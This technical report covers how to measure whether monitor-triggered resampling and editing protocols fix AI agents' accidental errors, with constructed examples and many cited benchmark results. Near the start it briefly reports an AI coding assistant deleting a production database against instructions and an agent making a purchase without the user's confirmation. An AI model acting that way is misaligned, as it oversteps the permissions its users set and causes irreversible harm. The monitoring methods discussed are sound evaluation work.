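# Measuring how much resampling and editing protocols repair the mistakes of AI agents

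## What resampling and editing do, and what counts as a repair

Resampling and editing are two ways of correcting an AI agent's mistakes while it is still working. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps. For example, it might look up a record, read the result, and then change another record. Under both methods, a second program checks each action the agent proposes and flags possible mistakes. A flagged action is replaced either by sampling the same agent again (resampling) or by having a second model rewrite the action (editing). Researchers first studied this approach as a safeguard against models that might misbehave on purpose, but this report covers accidental errors.

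Agents do make such errors in deployment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Customer service is convenient for studying the problem because the work is repetitive and the damage is easy to identify. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes agents that write refunds, cancellations and booking changes directly into a firm's records, so their mistakes result in wrong refunds instead of the wrong sentences an older chatbot would have produced.

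### A refund request

An example in *Agents as Software* (2026) introduces most of the terms. An agent handling a refund on order 4821 calls one tool to fetch the order details and another to check the return policy, then proposes a call to refund 127. Each call is an action, and a tool's response is an observation. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and observations in one run of the task. The monitor inspects each proposed action and passes or flags it. It can be a language model, but here it is a rule that the shop must have received the item before a refund. The monitor passes the two lookups and blocks the refund because its record of the run lists the return as not yet shipped.

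*CAST* (2026), which presents a method for training tool-using agents, sorts wrong actions into those that rest on invented or contradicted information, those that break a rule of the domain, and those that use the wrong tool. That refund was of the second kind, because the agent used the right tool and order number but acted too early. If the agent had instead invented an order number that belonged to another customer, the same rule would have allowed the refund whenever that customer's item was back in the warehouse. Whether a monitor catches a mistake depends on the kind of mistake, which is one reason to record the kind each test contains.

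The two lookups only read the database, while the refund changes it. Chen and colleagues therefore run their verifier only before state-changing actions. It checks whether the action targets the correct record with the correct scope and arguments, whether it respects what the customer still wants, and whether it would block something the agent has to do later.

### The protocol, step by step

The agent proposes an action, and the software around it holds the action back. In one version, described in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a monitor suspends the call, works out what state the call would leave the system in, and allows it only if that state complies with the policy.

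Next the monitor scores the action. A rule returns yes or no, while a model usually returns a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an action is flagged. A lower threshold catches more wrong actions but also flags more right ones. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured a similar tradeoff on shell commands by varying which checks the monitor ran. The full set of checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones, while a set more cautious about rejecting commands caught 73.5% and wrongly rejected 2.3%.

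Shell commands are fairly easy to check because the monitor can look up which options a program accepts, but answers are harder to judge. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an early monitor relied on a language model to judge whether the agent had made up its final answer. Of the monitor's 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

A flagged action then needs a replacement. In resampling, the agent receives the same history and generates another action. This only works if the sampling is random. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that a model that always took its most probable next token returned an identical program on every retry. In editing, a second model reads the history and the flagged action, often with the monitor's reason for the flag, and writes a different action. For order 4821, it might replace the refund with a message explaining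 how to return the item.

Some systems sit between the two. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, have a reviewer model criticise the proposed call, and the original agent revises it, for a set number of rounds or until the reviewer approves. The replacement comes from the same agent, as in resampling, but the agent has now seen its failed attempt and a complaint about it. Anyone who measures such a system has to write down exactly what the agent saw before it tried again, because the choice of control depends on it. (Best-of-n, in which a selector picks among n candidate actions, is a different procedure: it can spend the extra draws on actions that no monitor has flagged.)

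Finally, the software executes the replacement, and the agent moves on to its next action. A fix is a wrong action or outcome that the protocol turned into a right one, and a new error is the reverse. New errors can outweigh the fixes. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, built a monitor that coaches an agent when it gets stuck, then removed the part that decides whether the agent needs help. Without that part, the average reward on a simulated shopping site fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned with no assistance.

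### Before the action, after it, or from the start

What a repair consists of depends on whether the refund has already gone out.

If the monitor catches a wrong action before it runs, there is nothing to undo. A test can check whether the proposed action and its replacement were each right. Ta and colleagues favour intervening at this point because an agent that has deleted an alarm it should have updated can restore the alarm only if it still has the alarm's details. Althoubi adds that many wrong actions raise no error message. When edits addressed lines by number and the file had since shifted by one line, they silently corrupted 99.1% of the files, so a repair procedure that waits for an error message would not have started in those cases.

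Once an action such as a payment has gone through, repair means finding another action that reverses the damage, and there may not be one. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved the state of the environment immediately after 129 errors that agents had made in their own attempts at tasks. Before any model tried to recover, it demonstrated a working fix for 57 of the errors and proved that no fix existed for 15. Whether the other 57 could be fixed remained unknown. Tests of this kind of repair need to establish which errors are fixable, so that the unfixable ones are not counted as the agent's failures. They also need to score the repair separately from the rest of the task. On a set of customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 10 errors but completed none of the recoveries, because the users still did not get what they had asked for.

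The remaining option is to rerun the whole task. This is harmless if the failed attempt left nothing behind, as with a draft program that nobody has used. At a refund desk, however, the new run may start with a database in which the old refund already went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created cases where a tool call took effect but the confirmation never reached the agent. Simply retrying the call duplicated its effect in 53.33% of trials. These were retries of single calls, not whole tasks, but a full rerun against the same database faces the same problem. A test of reruns should therefore either start each attempt from the state the failed one left, or restore the original state and make clear that the result holds only where an operator can do the same.

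### Total gain and repair-specific gain

Total gain is S₁ − S₀, where S₀ is the share of tasks that the unaided agent completes and S₁ is the share of the same tasks that it completes under the protocol. Total gain rises when the protocol fixes mistakes and falls when it introduces new errors.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, define a matching quantity called policy gain, which is the expected outcome when a protocol reviews every action of some chosen kind minus the expected outcome when it never intervenes. They point out that adding up the effects of single reviews generally doesn't give this number, because each review changes what the agent does next and therefore which later actions there are to review. Total gain is therefore measured per finished task.

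For an operator deciding whether to switch a protocol on, total gain set against its cost is most of what matters. It leaves open why success went up. Every flagged action gets another attempt, and another attempt sometimes works for no better reason than that the agent's output varies. To find out what the critique or the edit contributed, an evaluator needs a control with the same monitor and the same budget but no repair information. The usual choice is blind resampling, in which the agent starts again from the original input and sees nothing of the failed attempt. Call the success rate under this control S_c. Repair-specific gain is S₁ − S_c, and total gain splits into two parts:

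S₁ − S₀ = (S_c − S₀) + (S₁ − S_c)

The difference S_c − S₀ is the effect of the flag and the extra attempt alone, and S₁ − S_c is the additional effect of the repair information, which can be negative.

Verma gave small code models up to eight retries on Python exercises they had failed. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the exercises without retries, 68.8% when it could see its failed program and the test results, and 74.9% with blind resampling. The extra attempts therefore raised the score by 18.3 points, and adding the repair information lowered it by 6.1. A comparison against no retries alone would have attributed a 12.2-point gain to the feedback. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the difference between retrying with feedback and blind resampling was no longer statistically detectable.

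İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar comparison with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Retries given the failed code and the facts from its test run solved 26 cases, and blind resampling also solved 26. These small models were writing single functions. A much larger model with access to a customer's order history may well benefit more from a critique, but that needs to be measured against blind resampling.

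Agents also recover without help. Ji and colleagues took 200 points that their monitor flagged for intervention and ran two copies of the agent from each, one with guidance and one without. Guided copies got past the failure in 60.5% of cases and unguided copies in 33.5%, as judged by the system's own verifier, which human annotators agreed with about four times in five. Guidance therefore raised the recovery rate by 27 percentage points. Counting every recovery after an intervention as a repair would have made the effect look more than twice as large.

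Another problem with success rates is that a task can pass with the error still in it. According to *Counsel* (2026), τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated customer service, grades a run by comparing the final database with a known goal state and checking that the agent communicated the required confirmations. *CXBench* (2026) shows two runs of a customer's dispute that end in the same state, although one agent skipped a mandatory step. A check of the final state accepts both runs.

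Dokme and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps. Agents resumed from a state that already contained an error, and 84 of these runs passed the task's own test. In 40 of the 84, the original error was still in place, and in some of those a duplicate payment remained. A claim about repair therefore requires checking, for each task, both whether it succeeded and whether the original error is gone.

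### A constructed example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A customer-service agent works through many tasks, each of which needs one state-changing action, such as a refund. A task succeeds if and only if the agent gets that action right. The agent does so with probability 0.95 on half of the tasks and 0.65 on the other half, so its mean success rate is 0.80.

An agent with 0.80 on every task would have the same mean. The split is there because real requests differ in difficulty and because it affects measures such as pass^k, the probability that all k independent runs of a task succeed.

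The monitor flags 75% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones, and an editor rewrites the flagged actions. The editor corrects 80% of the flagged wrong actions and keeps 95% of the flagged right ones right. These rates are the same for easy and hard tasks. The editor gets one try, and nothing checks its work before execution. If the protocol resamples instead, the new action is right with probability 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.65 on hard ones, independently of the action it replaces. Assuming independence favors resampling, since a real agent may well misread the same order twice.

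Over 1,000 tasks, the agent proposes on average 800 right actions and 200 wrong ones, and 175 of the wrong ones come from the harder half of the tasks. The monitor flags 150 of the wrong actions and misses the other 50. It also flags 80 of the right ones, so about a third of its 230 flags are false alarms. The editor could fix the 150 wrong actions it receives, but it can only leave the 80 right ones as they are or make them wrong.

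## Count the errors fixed, missed and newly made

When a task's outcome depends on one checked action, as in the constructed example, five rates determine the total gain. The agent proposes a wrong action with probability e. The monitor flags wrong actions at rate t and right actions at rate f. After a flag, the replacement is right with probability r_w if the original was wrong and r_c if it was right.

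Only flagged actions can change the success rate. A fix happens when the agent is wrong, the monitor flags the action and the replacement is right, which has probability e·t·r_w. A new error happens when the agent is right, the monitor flags the action anyway and the replacement is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)·f·(1 − r_c). The total gain is the difference:

S₁ − S₀ = e·t·r_w − (1 − e)·f·(1 − r_c)

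An evaluator has to measure r_w and r_c on actions that the monitor flagged. A random sample of mistakes can be misleading, because the mistakes a monitor flags may also be the easiest to repair.

In the constructed example the gain is

0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.120 − 0.004 = 0.116

so success rises from 0.80 to 0.916. Average counts over 1,000 tasks, again constructed, look like this:

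| | 200 wrong proposals | 800 right proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 50 missed errors | 720 left right |
| Flagged, replacement right | 120 fixes | 76 still right |
| Flagged, replacement wrong | 30 errors not repaired | 4 new errors |

The protocol leaves 84 failed tasks. The monitor missed 50 errors, and the editor failed to repair 30 and created 4. A perfect editor would raise the success rate to 0.95, and a perfect monitor with the existing editor would raise it to 0.96.

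The success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.975 on the easy tasks and from 0.65 to 0.857 on the hard ones. The hard tasks account for 105 of the 120 fixes, but more than half of the new errors occur on easy tasks, where the agent had more correct actions that could be changed to wrong ones.

A "fix rate" is hard to interpret without its denominator, because the same 120 fixes are 12% of all tasks, 60% of wrong actions, 80% of the wrong actions that reached the editor, and 52% of all flags.

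### When errors are rare

As an agent improves, a protocol has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct actions to spoil. Setting the gain to zero gives the false-flag rate at which the protocol stops helping:

f* = e·t·r_w / ((1 − e)·(1 − r_c))

With the example's error rate of 20%, f* is 3. No rate can exceed 1, so the protocol would help even if the monitor flagged every right action. If the agent erred on only 1% of tasks and nothing else changed, f* would be 0.006 / 0.0495, or about 0.12. The example's monitor flags 10% of right actions, which is only slightly below that threshold. Over 10,000 tasks, the protocol would fix 60 errors and make about 50 new ones. If the monitor flagged 13% of right actions, the protocol would make more errors than it fixed.

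In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) derives the equivalent formula for models that revise their answers without new information. Llama-3.1-70B at first answered about 89% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and made 5.4% of the right ones wrong. Because most of its answers were already right, this amounted to 122 corrections and 159 new errors, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

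Even an accurate monitor can lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic model to predict whether a run would fail. On held-out tasks, it rated a failing sample as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. They then tried it on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. When the critic predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. GLM-4.7's success rate stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64.0% to 38.0%.

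With a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, they also triggered the same intervention at random, about as often as the critic had. The success rate was 57.0% with no intervention, 51.0% when the critic triggered it and 49.0% when it was triggered at random, so most of the damage apparently came from interrupting the agent at all.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. The pilot estimates the baseline failure rate p, the share r of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the share d of successes that it turns into failures. The intervention helps when p > d / (r + d). In the constructed example, r is 0.60 and d is 0.005, so the intervention helps any agent that fails on more than about 0.8% of tasks.

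Their own pilot used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of tasks. With r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the break-even failure rate was about 82%. The model failed more often than that, so they expected a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding a warning to the agent's history raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

### Why the net gain is not enough

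Revision hardly changed two models' scores on 1,319 grade-school maths problems in Zhang's study. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before revision and the same 533 afterwards. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216 because it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. Revision wasted computation on OLMo, but with Phi it would have given users wrong answers to problems the model had already solved.

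Operators may also care more about some outcomes than others. Blocking a refund that a customer was owed might be worse than failing to catch a mistake the agent would have made anyway. If a new error does λ times as much harm as a fix does good, the second term of the gain formula is multiplied by λ. In the 1% example, the protocol stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds about 1.2. This calculation requires separate figures for fixes and new errors, so the net gain alone is not enough.

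In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open models 150 competition-mathematics questions, sampled 16 responses to each question, and took the most common answer as the model's vote. They then collected eight more attempts and replaced the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer.

The eight attempts came from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from reasoning by another model. With programs and k = 5, the method fixed 2.81 errors and introduced 0.67 new ones per 100 cases. With k = 6, it fixed 2.59 and introduced none. The net gains are close, at 2.15 and 2.59 points, so a reader who saw only those might consider the settings interchangeable. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything, and at k = 7 and k = 8 it replaced no votes.

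Requiring stricter agreement can only reduce the number of replacements, so fewer new errors don't necessarily mean that each replacement is more reliable. When the other model was more accurate than the first, 84% of replacements were fixes at k = 7, but only 54% were at k = 8. The unanimous replacements at k = 8 came from just five distinct questions, too few to conclude that unanimity made replacements less reliable. For the same reason, although programs introduced no new errors at k = 6, this is weak evidence that they never do.

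Ma and Zhang also compared the combination with using the other model alone. Qwen3-30B's attempts raised the accuracy of a weaker 8-billion-parameter model by 14.0 points at k = 5. A vote among the same eight Qwen responses did about as well (0.4 points better, with a confidence interval that included zero) without the weaker model's 16 responses. Anyone with a stronger editing model should make the same comparison, because if the editor is much better than the agent, it may be simpler to let the editor do the job.

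Comparing two separate runs of each task can also badly inflate the counts of fixes and new errors. If the unaided agent from the constructed example runs twice on 1,000 tasks, on average about 138 tasks fail the first time and succeed the second, and about 138 do the reverse, because (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 2 = 0.1375. If the second run were labelled "protocol", a protocol that does nothing would appear to make 138 fixes and 138 new errors. The net gain would still be right on average. This effect may account for some of the 56% disruption rate in the ALFWorld pilot, since an agent that succeeds on about one task in ten could easily fail a task it has just passed.

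In a one-action task, an evaluator can score each flagged action and its replacement within the same run. In longer tasks, the evaluator can save the state when an action is flagged, then continue from there both with and without the repair.

### Errors the agent would have corrected anyway

So far we have assumed that a wrong action means a failed task, but in a longer run the agent may notice its mistake and correct it. Suppose the agent would later have corrected 45 of the 150 wrong actions that the monitor flags. If 120 of those 150 tasks succeed with the editor, the editor's contribution is 75 tasks, although a log of replaced actions would still show 120 fixes.

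*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors without outside help. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 trajectories and 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of those errors, or 52%. Most of the trajectories come from OSWorld, where agents operate desktop applications and browsers through screenshots. The rest come from Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites.

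Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently marked the errors. For each error, they recorded the step where it began, the first sign that the agent had noticed it, and an observable condition that would count as recovery. The recovery point is the first step where that condition holds. An error that returns after recovery counts as a new event, but failed attempts to correct an error belong to the original event. Three researchers then separately checked every annotation, and together they relabelled the whole trajectory wherever the two models had disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels, so their judgments were not fully independent.

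In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For instance, an agent might flip between two product pages for a while and then buy the right product. A count limited to explicit self-corrections would miss these cases.

Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks. Agents typically noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to correct it varied more, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps. A protocol that intervenes a few steps after an error will therefore often act after the agent has recovered. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system that corrects coding agents, reports cases where the agent recovered before the guidance reached it.

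On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. On tasks where all three made errors, the rates were 43.8%, 52.7% and 64.4% respectively, so differences in task difficulty do not explain the gap between the two Claude models. An agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors on the web tasks. Those records lacked screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

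An agent can recover from every error and still fail the task. Among 727 trajectories with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These are correlations, and easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

Other studies found much less self-recovery. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to examine runs by Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and on BFCL, a set of multi-turn tool-use tasks. The agent recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also reports that agents rarely detect or recover from a first mistake.

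The smaller model is one likely reason for the gap with ReInBench, and the setting may be another. A click in the wrong field shows up in the next screenshot, but a refund to the wrong customer can return the same confirmation message as a correct one. ReInBench's 52% may therefore not apply to agents that issue refunds.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a predictor that estimates, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will recover. Its inputs are the task goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. A final model combines scores from several classifiers trained on past errors with a separate prediction from a language model. The test set contained 238 errors from tasks not used in training.

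The main measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the two possible outcomes and averages the two scores. On errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReCoF scored 73.5%, compared with 68.8% for simply asking GLM-5.3-Flash for a prediction. The scores were 74.2% and 72.9% on errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 73.0% and 61.7% on errors by Kimi K2.5. ReCoF's lead for Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than the variation between repeated fits of its final model, so it could be noise.

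Depending on the agent, ReCoF caught 59% to 75% of the errors that stayed unresolved. The agents went on to correct about 30% of the errors that ReCoF predicted would stay unresolved. Duan and colleagues gave ReCoF the step that contained each error, so its results assume perfect error detection. They also never carried out the interventions it would have recommended.

Predicting whether an agent will correct an error on its own isn't enough to decide whether to use a protocol, because the protocol may not be able to correct the error either. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes by branching ALFWorld runs from the same state. One copy of the agent continued normally, while the other first looked at its surroundings again, which they call a refresh. The agent always chose its most probable next token, which removes the random variation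 that affects comparisons of separate runs.

In runs where the researchers had replaced the current observation with an outdated one, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures across 106 tasks. When the observations were correct, it fixed 2 failures and caused 6 new ones. The effect also depended on when the refresh came. Among the 93 tasks that the agent completed with unaltered observations, refreshing immediately after an outdated observation raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, and refreshing one action later raised it by 11.8.

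Xiao and colleagues then trained a model to predict success with and without a refresh. Over 300 test runs, refreshing only where the predicted benefit justified the risk fixed 11 errors and made 2 new ones, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler rule was to refresh whenever an observation looked faulty. It refreshed about as often, fixed 6 errors and made no new ones. The difference in net gain was too small to establish which rule is better.

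Ji and colleagues report that Sentry, the coaching monitor described earlier, resolved 81.7% of 939 detected failures, but this figure is not compared with how often agents recovered without help. It also includes malformed actions, which counted as resolved if the agent then produced an action that the environment would accept. The same branching allows a comparison with unaided agents. In 200 branched pairs, which left out malformed actions, the guided copy finished with a better score than the unguided copy in 74, the same score in 101 and a worse score in 25.

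### Runs with many actions

A simple baseline for success on a long task multiplies the success rates of its individual actions. If a task required five actions at the constructed example's rates, the success rate would be 0.80⁵, or 0.33, without the protocol and 0.916⁵, or 0.64, with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents the general formula, pᴺ for N necessary steps that are each right with probability p. At p = 0.99, the result falls below one half at 69 steps. Actual success rates can differ from this baseline because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely.

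A simple model with three states shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A run with an error becomes clean again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise keeps the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. With these values, a run that starts clean has a 43% chance of avoiding failure over 50 steps if r = 0 and an 83% chance if r = 0.30, even though the rate of new errors is the same. A protocol can therefore help a long run by speeding up recovery, which the one-action formula leaves out.

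*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes, still visible in its history, make further mistakes more likely. A manual review of failed runs found patterns resembling this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was wrong. If the effect is real, e is not constant, and fixing an early error may prevent several later ones. Leaving the failed attempt in the agent's history may then undo part of that benefit.

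False alarms also accumulate. If flags are independent, a monitor that flags 10% of right actions will raise at least one false alarm in 88% of runs with 20 right actions. With the constructed editor, which spoils 5% of the right actions it receives, almost 10% of otherwise perfect runs would gain a new error. Assuming independence may understate the harm. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues traced nearly all the harm to interventions in the first two steps. Undoing one action often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions.

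Finally, a fix may not last. In *BiVerify* (2026), a system that repeatedly checks and revises mathematical answers corrected 288 wrong answers at some point, but only 261 were still right at the end. In one set of agent runs by Dokme and colleagues, 10 of the 57 runs that corrected an error later undid the correction. Counting fixes as they are made would include these lost repairs, so in long tasks a fix should count only if it is still in place at the end.

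## Choose a success measure: average success, pass@k and pass^k

In the constructed example, editing raises the agent's average success rate from 0.80 to 0.916. An operator may also want to know how likely the agent is to get the same request right every time. Because a model's output is partly random, an agent can handle one refund request correctly and get an identical one wrong.

Let ρ be the probability that one run of a particular task succeeds. If runs are independent, three measures follow from it:

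- pass@1 = ρ, the probability that a single run succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = ρᵏ, the probability that all k runs succeed

All three are equal when k is 1, but they separate quickly as k grows. On one of the example's hard tasks, where ρ is 0.65, pass@8 is 0.9998 and pass^8 is 0.03.

pass@k is the older measure and suits code generation, where a test suite can pick the working program out of several attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which normally get only one chance with each user. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of their retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. That first version of the benchmark had faults of its own. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later check that found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. An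 agent that behaves correctly on a task with a wrong answer key fails every run, which looks just like a consistent mistake.

### Estimate the measures from repeated runs

Nobody knows ρ in advance, so an evaluator runs each task N times and counts the successes, c. The unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

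Both formulas count subsets of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times and succeeds three times, and k is 2. Five runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, six contain one, and one contains none, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 and the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10. Each pair is a fair sample of what happens when the agent runs the task twice, so the share of all-success pairs equals the true pass^2 on average. The overlap between pairs affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value.

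N must be at least k. When they are equal, there is only one subset, so pass^k is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. Many benchmarks use three runs. *E-Bench* (2026), whose tasks require exact changes to a product's records, reports that Kimi-K3 averaged 73.79%, succeeding at least once on 87.62% of tasks and every time on 58.82%. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for coding agents. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 43.49% but passed 29.2% of tasks on all three attempts.

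### Count runs of the whole protocol

In these formulas, a run is one execution of the task under the protocol, from the customer's first message to the final state of the database. If the monitor flags an action and the agent draws three replacements before one passes, that still counts as one run with one outcome. Measuring pass^8 requires at least eight separate runs, each starting from the same database state.

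Treating redraws as repeated runs gives the wrong figure even for average success. On a hard task in the constructed example, at least one of two independent draws is right with probability 1 − 0.35², or about 0.88. The resampling protocol succeeds with a probability of only 0.80, because the monitor misses some wrong actions and some redraws replace a right action with a wrong one. The two probabilities would be equal if the monitor flagged every wrong action and no right ones.

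Pass^k can also depend on the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel computation. They note that this may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature. Resampling depends on random output, so an evaluator should measure a resampling protocol's pass^k at the temperature the protocol will use.

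### Calculate pass^k for each task before averaging

In the constructed example, the unaided agent's pass^8 is 0.95⁸ = 0.663 on easy tasks and 0.65⁸ = 0.032 on hard ones. Half the tasks are of each kind, so the average is 0.348. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives 0.80⁸ = 0.168, less than half the correct figure. For k above 1, this shortcut is correct only when every task has the same success rate ρ. Otherwise it gives too low a figure, because ρᵏ curves upward and the easy tasks raise the average more than the hard ones lower it.

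The same calculation with the editor, whose success rates are 0.975 and 0.857, gives these constructed figures:

| | Unaided agent | With editing |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.800 | 0.916 |
| pass@8 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| pass^3 | 0.566 | 0.778 |
| pass^8 | 0.348 | 0.554 |
| pass^20 | 0.179 | 0.326 |

Editing adds 12 points to average success and 21 points to pass^8. It adds almost nothing to pass@8, because the unaided agent nearly always succeeds at least once in eight attempts. An evaluator who reported only pass@8 would conclude that editing doesn't help. The table also shows why a pass^3 score from one benchmark can't be compared with a pass^20 score from another.

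### Equal average gains can move pass^k in opposite directions

Suppose three other protocols each raise average success by 2.5 points, but on different tasks. These figures are constructed as well:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.825 − 0.025 = 0.800 | 0.348 |
| Perfects easy tasks | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Helps hard tasks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.361 |
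| Helps hard tasks, harms easy ones | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.265 |

The slope of ρᵏ, which is kρᵏ⁻¹, explains the difference. For k = 8, the slope is about 5.6 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.4 at ρ = 0.65, so the same small improvement in ρ raises pass^8 about 14 times as much on the easy task as on the hard one.

The case in the last row is a real risk for repair protocols, because the new errors they introduce tend to fall on easy tasks. A protocol can raise average success by fixing many difficult requests and still make the agent less reliable on routine ones.

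This weighting doesn't always match what an operator wants. A customer with a complicated booking gains a lot if the agent's chance of success rises from 0.65 to 0.75, but that improvement adds little to pass^8. Publishing each task's success rate with and without the protocol lets readers apply their own weights.

### How agents compare over 20 runs

These differences are largest when a benchmark repeats each task many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, played by GPT-5.4-mini, and changes records through tools. A program then compares the final database with the required end state, and 30 tasks also include a check of the agent's final reply.

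The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, starting from a fresh copy of the database each time. The results for eight of the models were:

| Model | pass@1 | Succeeded at least once (pass@20) | Succeeded in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 241 tasks (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 128 tasks (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 82 tasks (16.2%) |
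| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 102 tasks (20.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 231 tasks (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 68 tasks (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 44 tasks (8.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 70 tasks (13.8%) |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by pass@1 but second by the number of tasks it completed every time. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed slightly more tasks 20 times out of 20, even though its average success is 25 points lower than Kimi-K3's.

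Raising the average success rate to the kth power can badly underestimate pass^k. In these results, GPT-5.4's average gives 0.6536²⁰, or about 0.02%, but the model completed 25.2% of tasks in all 20 runs.

Resampling from the same agent is most promising on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, so the spread of outcomes gives a rough idea of what it could achieve. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 tasks and Astra on 129, so resampling would probably help GPT-5.4 more. Astra failed every run on 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. Fixing Astra's consistent failures may require an editor with information or abilities that Astra lacks, although failing all 20 runs of a task does not prove that an agent can never succeed at it.

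Li and colleagues mostly report the plug-in estimate of pass^20, (c/N)ᵏ, which replaces ρ with the observed success rate and is biased upward. GPT-5.2 gets a pass^20 of 11.75%, although it completed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs. The difference comes from tasks that it failed in only a few runs. A task with 19 successes contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, to the plug-in estimate and nothing to the unbiased one. This partial credit adds the equivalent of almost 16 tasks to GPT-5.2's score. Grok-4.3 gets a plug-in score of 0.72% without having completed any task in all 20 runs.

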